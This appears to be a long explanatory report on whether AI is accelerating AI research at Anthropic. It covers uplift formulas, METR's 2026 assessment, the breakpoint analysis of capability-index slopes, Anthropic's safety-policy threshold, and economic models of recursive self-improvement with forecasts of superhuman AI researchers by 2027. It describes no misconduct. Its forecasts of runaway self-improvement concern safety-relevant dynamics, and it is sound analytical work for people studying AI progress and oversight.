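Greenblatt's estimate has two parts. Research on better algorithms and training methods needs both labour and compute for experiments. If serial uplift is *L* and compute for experiments grows by a factor *C*, that research speeds up by *L*^0.55^*C*^0.45^. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to such research, and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. With compute for experiments held fixed, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

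$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

An uplift of 4 makes algorithmic research 2.14 times faster and overall progress 1.76 times faster. To double overall progress, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times faster, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. An uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times faster.

Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind its estimate, so outsiders have to guess why it is so much higher. Changing one assumption at a time in Greenblatt's formula shows which ones could account for the difference:

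| Assumption | Serial uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's central guess | 5.3 |
| Labour matters more (exponents 0.7 for labour, 0.3 for compute) | 3.7 |
| Labour matters less (exponents 0.3 and 0.7) | 21 |
| All progress comes from algorithms, none from larger training runs | 3.5 |
| Compute is a tighter bottleneck (elasticity 0.55 between labour and compute) | about 50 |

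Greenblatt considers both alternative pairs of exponents somewhat plausible, so the answer could range from about 4 to 21 even without Anthropic's estimate. Kwa uses the 3.5 when discussing the speed of research and development, which excludes the direct effect of larger training runs. Greenblatt believes that a model from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would require about 8.

The last row comes closest to Anthropic's 40. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, so faster researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments. At lower elasticities, they soon run out of ways to do this. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, even infinitely fast researchers could make overall progress only 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt thinks the true elasticity is closer to 1, at least for increases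 of less than about 30-fold, but nobody has measured it at a frontier company.

Anthropic's statement may also have started from a lower number than 4. It refers to an order of magnitude more than "what we observe", and the company thought the poll result was somewhat high. If the true serial uplift was 1.55, as Greenblatt guessed, ten times that would be 15.5. This would double progress if the exponent on labour were about 0.33, a value within the range Greenblatt finds plausible. Much of the dispute could therefore come from using "uplift" for both a poll answer and serial uplift.

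They may also mean different things by "doubling". Greenblatt's formula gives the immediate gain, and Greenblatt deliberately leaves out that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's system card, as Kwa quotes it, refers to a "sustained" doubling, which needs a larger uplift than a brief one because keeping up the pace takes more labour each month.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) allows for this when working backwards from METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI is responsible for the doubling, algorithmic research must be going roughly 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so the required uplift is the square of that speedup, between 4 and 9. After several months at the faster pace, the required uplift might be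 about 10. By then, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12.

These later figures fit Greenblatt's conversion better than Anthropic's. Staff-reported uplift roughly tripled between the spring and the autumn, from 4 to 12, well short of a tenfold rise. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was already just below 2 in August. Greenblatt's forecast of the pace of progress was less accurate. An uplift of 1.55 would make progress only 1.2 times faster, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The error is most likely in the guess about uplift, though the formula could also be wrong.

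Extra compute could also explain part of the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress requires an uplift of 5.3 if compute for experiments stays the same, but only 3 if that compute also doubles.

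## Judging whether progress has sped up and why

If AI has made researchers several times more productive, the models they build should be improving faster than before. Checking this means judging both whether progress has accelerated and whether AI is the cause. A company's models can also improve faster because it hired more people, bought more chips or found a better way to train. The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period, so it measures only the change of pace, not its cause.

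### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined both questions in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, they also saw metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up the company, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that Anthropic could turn down requests for data.

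*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR's review while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That is the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, according to Brinsa, so it was not unanimous. The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index:

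| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise METR |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower on the index than it was, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading and 1.9 the better estimate.

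Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. But the redacted evidence would not have settled whether progress has sped up or why. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Measuring a change of slope

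Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a capabilities index that the institute built from mathematics benchmarks. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Because difficult and easy questions share a scale, models that took different tests can still be compared. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer to a given question by the same factor, so steady growth on the index means steadily multiplying odds.

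According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, the company's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a chosen date called the breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

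Public scores are enough to show how this works. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, a gain of 23.4 points in 1.74 years, or 13.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, which is 24.1 points in 0.96 years, or 25.1 a year. The ratio is 1.9. Moving the breakpoint to an earlier model changes the answer:

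| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 13.5 | 25.1 | 1.9 |

The table is only an illustration, not an alternative to METR's estimate, because its lines join just three scores and the 174 comes from an edition of the index about a year newer than the rest. But any analysis that compares growth before and after a breakpoint depends on which date is chosen. If progress actually sped up in autumn 2025, an earlier breakpoint counts slower months as part of the fast period and understates the acceleration. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the one that shows the largest speedup will find acceleration even if there was none.

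An error in a single score can also change the estimated speedup. Epoch's confidence interval for Opus 4.5, the model at the breakpoint, runs from 146.6 to 152.6. A lower score there makes the earlier line shallower and the later one steeper, so the ratio of their slopes is 2.5 at the bottom of the interval and 1.5 at the top. METR had more models, including unreleased ones, but its interval is about as wide.

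A two-line fit can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, except that one unusually strong model adds an extra 9 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year rises by 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times the underlying pace. Progress after the jump returns to 15 points a year, so a forecast based on the fitted slope would be too high.

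Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that it was just a larger model, trained with more compute than the trend would predict, and that progress would slow again with later models. Mowshowitz considers this reading valid, though doubtful, based on public models alone. The unreleased models in METR's data count against it because they kept improving rapidly after the jump.

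The data may reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The data fitted quite well with a slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one. These refits are informal and use the few points METR could show. Two of the unreleased models also appear to be earlier or later versions of public ones, so they add less independent evidence than unrelated models would.

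### The speedup of 2024

AI progress has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company on its public index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both dates fall near the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model in Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated breakpoint in the index, so breakpoints are evidently only a rough guide to when something changed.

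In an April 2026 study, Epoch checked the finding more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures (Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index). The best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

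Nobody seriously credits AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because they were not yet good enough to help much. Progress can therefore double in pace for other reasons, and perhaps it did at Anthropic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the industry's speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's public scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace increased by about the same factor. If each company has doubled its pace once, the simplest explanation may be that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

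This is the best rival explanation so far. It would also help explain why METR's factor falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since their faster progress would already be part of the baseline. But Anthropic had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, well before its own break, although it may not have scaled up the training until later.

OpenAI's recent scores offer a partial test, because a company that has already had its speedup from reasoning should not speed up again for the same reason. The size of any second speedup depends on where the trend is split. OpenAI gained 13.5 points a year on Epoch's index from o1-preview to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then about 24 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If the trend is split at GPT-5, in August 2025, the pace rose only from 16 points a year to 19. Public data therefore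 can't yet rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Cotra describes a model's capability as depending on "effective compute", the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If training compute triples every year and efficiency improves ninefold, effective compute grows 27-fold. Doubling the pace of progress would require two years' growth in one, or 27 × 27 = 729-fold. If efficiency still improved ninefold, training compute would have to grow 81-fold that year instead of threefold. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures, and a change anywhere near that size would be hard to miss.

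This leaves the researchers' discoveries as the explanation, but AI is not necessarily responsible for them. More researchers, or the same researchers with more chips for their experiments, can also make more discoveries. METR's finding concerns the scale of training, so it does not rule out Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This figure is a judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce by calculation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR gave little weight to internal Slack polls in which staff put their uplift as high as 12, because people had answered without much thought. It also found that AI had not yet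 independently completed any major, high-impact model-training task. AI contributed mostly by making people faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

METR thinks that other factors mattered more when the acceleration began, in late 2025. The timing supports this. A new model takes time to affect the next one, because researchers have to learn to use it well and training takes months. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in a released model. So the agents that could have contributed to an acceleration in October 2025 were the ones available that spring and summer, when METR was finding in a trial that AI slowed experienced developers down.

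Hiring is the non-AI factor visible in the published assessment. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest cause, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher favoured another non-AI explanation, which Anthropic blacked out. Outsiders can't tell whether that factor was a one-off, such as a new training method, or is still adding to the pace.

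The reference period may also make the estimate too low. Anthropic's engineers were already getting help from AI during 2025, so the "old" rate includes some of its effect. A comparison with a period of no AI help would give a larger factor.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

These estimates bear on the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. The exact test is more detailed than a simple doubling. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

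- it observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research;
- the increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A threshold of this kind addresses a weakness in earlier safety arguments. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

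Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

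METR read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

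METR was right about this. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but no method in use can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even with more data, METR's own interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A reader of the public statement would reasonably have thought Anthropic was some way short of its threshold, when the company could not tell whether it had crossed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

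Anthropic's published estimates then rose. According to Mowshowitz, the figure was at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn, and about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. In early November, the company told investors in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it.

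Whether Cotra is right depends on the policy's wording as well as the data. METR's estimated speedup of 2 times is relative to the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On Epoch's public scores, Claude models gained 15.2 points a year between February 2024 and February 2025. The pace since Opus 4.5 is only 1.65 times that rate, compared with 1.9 times the average over the whole period before it.

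Another complication is that AI may account for only part of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace at that share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. But the policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that the increase be *plausibly* attributable to AI, and it covers accelerations that Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed. Under those lenient terms, the threshold has probably been met. On the published evidence, the stricter claim that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace is about as likely to be true as false.

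### Benchmark gains and open-ended work

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that make up the AECI. Progress on work without clear answers may not have accelerated. The three measures on which Epoch found the 2024 speedup concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line, with no speedup. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to reliably detect a speedup.

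*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this case most forcefully, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with the length of real tasks that agents finish equally reliably. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when the same models were used on both sides of the comparison. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

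Naam's article answers several criticisms. One is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the request was confused or a system was down, and no model could finish them. This matters a great deal at 80% reliability. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. The success rates that OpenAI published for delegated tasks in March and October, fitted with the same curve as before, show how much:

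| Horizon on delegated tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 0.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3× |
| 80% reliability on possible tasks, if a fifth are impossible | 21 minutes | 46 minutes | 2.3× |

The shorter horizons are extrapolated from tasks of several hours, so the minutes are very approximate. Still, the first two rows support Naam. Agents became able to finish much longer tasks some of the time, but the tasks they could finish reliably hardly got longer. In the last row, though, the improvement looks almost as fast at 80% reliability as at 50%. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore depends on how many of OpenAI's delegated tasks are impossible, which nobody outside the company knows. The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is more robust, since 46 minutes is still far below 26.7 hours.

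Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above GPT-6.2 Astra when Epoch tested them on its own staff's work, which gives this some support. But a lead big enough to explain a gap of 30 times or more would be extraordinary. Naam asks Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's, which would settle the question.

Benchmarks can badly overstate what agents can do and still measure acceleration correctly. This would happen if agents always managed real tasks one thirtieth as long as their benchmark horizon. The benchmark trend would be misleading about pace only if the gap widened. Finding out whether real work has accelerated would require comparable success rates from before October 2025, but OpenAI's published series for delegated tasks begins in March 2026.

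## Forecasting whether the acceleration will compound

Anthropic is making progress at about twice its old pace. This may be a one-time increase, or each generation of models may speed up the research behind the next, so that the pace keeps rising. Economists distinguish these cases with a model they first built to study innovation in general.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let *A* be the efficiency of a company's software, meaning how much AI work the company gets from a given stock of chips, and let *R* be its research effort. In the standard model, *A* grows at the rate

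$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to extra effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make *A* grow twice as fast. At lower values they add less, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size sees its growth rate halve each time *A* doubles.

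A human research team grows only as fast as the company hires. But suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, the AI workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find, and progress slows.

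Take a first doubling of 6 months. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, because 2^−0.2^ is 0.87. The times add up to a finite total,

$$6 + 6(0.87) + 6(0.87)^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-0.87} \approx 46 \text{ months}$$

so in the model *A* becomes infinite after about 46 months. With λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and *A* never becomes infinite.

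| Doublings of *A* | Months if λ − β = 0.2 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| 20 | 43 | 120 | 605 |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first couple of years, so someone with noisy measurements of *A* could be well into the first case before being sure of it.

Full automation would also raise the initial pace of progress, whatever the sign of λ − β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that its chips can generate by the number of tokens an agent uses on a day's research. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands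 of human researchers, so progress could be much faster at first even if the feedback loop then faded.

The derivation also assumes that AI does all the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption by treating research as many interdependent tasks. Better software then makes AI more efficient and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the extreme case, research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI labour is already plentiful. Reducing the human-only share from 10% to 5% would then let the same staff support twice as much research, but more efficient AI would add nothing if the share stayed at 10%. For progress to compound before full automation, AI has to keep taking over new kinds of work as well as doing its present work more efficiently.

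### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

Nobody expects *A* to become infinite. Chips have a maximum speed and some algorithms are already near their limits, so λ − β must eventually turn negative.

Each round of the loop also takes time, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a new model takes three months to build, the loop completes 15 rounds in 46 months, and 15 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. In the accelerating example, the sixth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run now. From then on, the equation requires efficiency to double more than once per training run. Companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, but nobody knows how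 much they could gain that way.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to log *A*, its doubling time keeps falling, but not fast enough for *A* to become infinite by any finite date. The standard equation excludes this case because it allows only powers of *A*, so the end date it gives partly results from the choice of formula.

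These limits matter less for the early years. A process that levels off after ten doublings has still made software a thousand times more efficient, and in the accelerating case those doublings take under three years.

### Estimates of λ and β

Researchers usually report the ratio *r* = λ/β, and progress would accelerate if *r* exceeds 1. Companies in industries such as farming and semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. Software looks more favourable to acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

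Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues combine these with a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

That timetable depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data determine less precisely than the ratio. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a similar ratio of 1.25, based on earlier estimates for software, but sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, a difference of only 0.08. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, progress would take about six years to become ten times faster, and by then software would have to be about three trillion times more efficient. Software would probably reach physical limits first. Two estimates can therefore both predict acceleration but differ on whether it would be noticeable.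 An average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because λ is supposed to reflect duplicated effort and so should not exceed 1.

The estimates also have deeper problems. They come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth, which would make *r* too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make it too low. Ho and Whitfill count researchers as the people publishing papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also measure how much cheaper it became to *train* a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much the model costs to *use*.

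Counting researchers may also be the wrong approach because, as Chan and colleagues note, a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If smarter models matter more than extra copies, the loop is stronger than the equation implies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on returns to software research as inconclusive, but treats runaway growth as plausible enough to prepare for. The later estimates don't justify a much more confident conclusion.

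### Is the loop strong enough already?

A loop could become self-sustaining while people still do some of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In their model this requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times k > 1$$

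The first factor is the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The second, *u*, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third, *k*, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

They set the first factor at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and *k* at 6.5. Each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. To see how close AI companies are to that, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring and divided it evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Each point then multiplies productivity by 4^1/16^, or about 1.09, which is a gain of about 9%. The poll answer was probably too high, so the true figure may be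 lower.

Staff have since reported a 12-fold uplift. Claude models gained 24 points in the year after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Even if AI gave no help at the start of that year and multiplied researchers' output by 12 by the end, the uplift would have grown by about 11% per point, which is still below the threshold.

But the threshold could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, the first factor becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which even the 9% from spring would exceed. At 1.5 times, an estimate for small models, the threshold rises to about 42%. It would also be higher if research effort is growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research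 effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. The data don't show whether the companies have passed the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. They want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents, which would do more than another staff poll to show whether the acceleration will compound.

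### The compute objection

AI systems doing research, like human researchers, need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips for experiments grows slowly, adding more AI labour helps less and less. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which was also the source of the earlier disagreement over how much uplift it takes to double progress.

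Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated that elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The second accounted for the growing compute demands of experiments at the scale of frontier models. Its elasticity was close to zero, meaning that extra labour was nearly useless without more compute.

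Suppose a company quadruples its compute for experiments while its largest training run also becomes four times bigger. The company can run four times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if ideas have to be tested at close to full scale. More efficient algorithms don't automatically help, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but make the frontier run effectively bigger by the same factor.

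The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers already forecast the loss of big models from small ones, and AI might get better at this. But some methods work only at scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports one researcher's comment that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

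An extreme formula shows what this could mean. If *T* is training compute, let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing. The company would then have to build more data centres before it could benefit from further improvements in algorithms.

In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation, asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster, had joined the company while compute kept growing as usual. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, far less than the 900-fold increase in labour. The formula that Greenblatt used for Anthropic gives about 28 times if the whole 900-fold increase works like extra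 speed, and about 5 times if the extra copies add nothing.

The interviewees also saw ways to get more out of the same chips. AI systems doing research could catch subtle bugs before a run, stop hopeless experiments early and read every relevant paper before choosing the next experiment. The interviewees thought small experiments would gain most, since writing the code makes up more of their cost. Even the lowest guess was a doubling. The five interviewees are a weak sample because the interviewers already knew them, but they did run such experiments for a living.

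METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic found that progress roughly doubled although training compute did not grow faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. The finding doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

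The total computing capacity of AI chips is also growing, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and revenue from better models pays for more chips. Even if compute tightly limits AI research, progress could therefore still be fast, but not far faster than the construction of chip factories and data centres allows. In that case, local opposition to data centres, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first quarter of 2026, would slow AI research as well.

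### The forecasts for 2027

Cotra gives the most direct extrapolation. She argues that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up researchers' work about tenfold, and better models should speed it up more. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Staff-reported uplift tripled in about seven months, reaching 12 in October. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 100 by the end of 2027, and Greenblatt's formula would put progress at about nine times the old pace. The formula does not account for ideas getting harder to find, which would slow progress. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, says the uplift behind the current doubling could be substantially more or less than tenfold.

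*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a more exact milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches it when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

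They reached the first forecast by several routes:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their simulation model, keeping only runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The recent rate of improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| The growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
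| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it appears, because they all rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be partly temporary, most of the forecast dates will move together.

The earliest date also comes from a model that had just made a poor forecast. In August, even the version with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate leaves a small share of them, in which progress is fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

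Extrapolating automation levels is even less reliable. Claude led under 1% of research and development in February and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% by February 2027. Neither date would mean full automation, because humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads".

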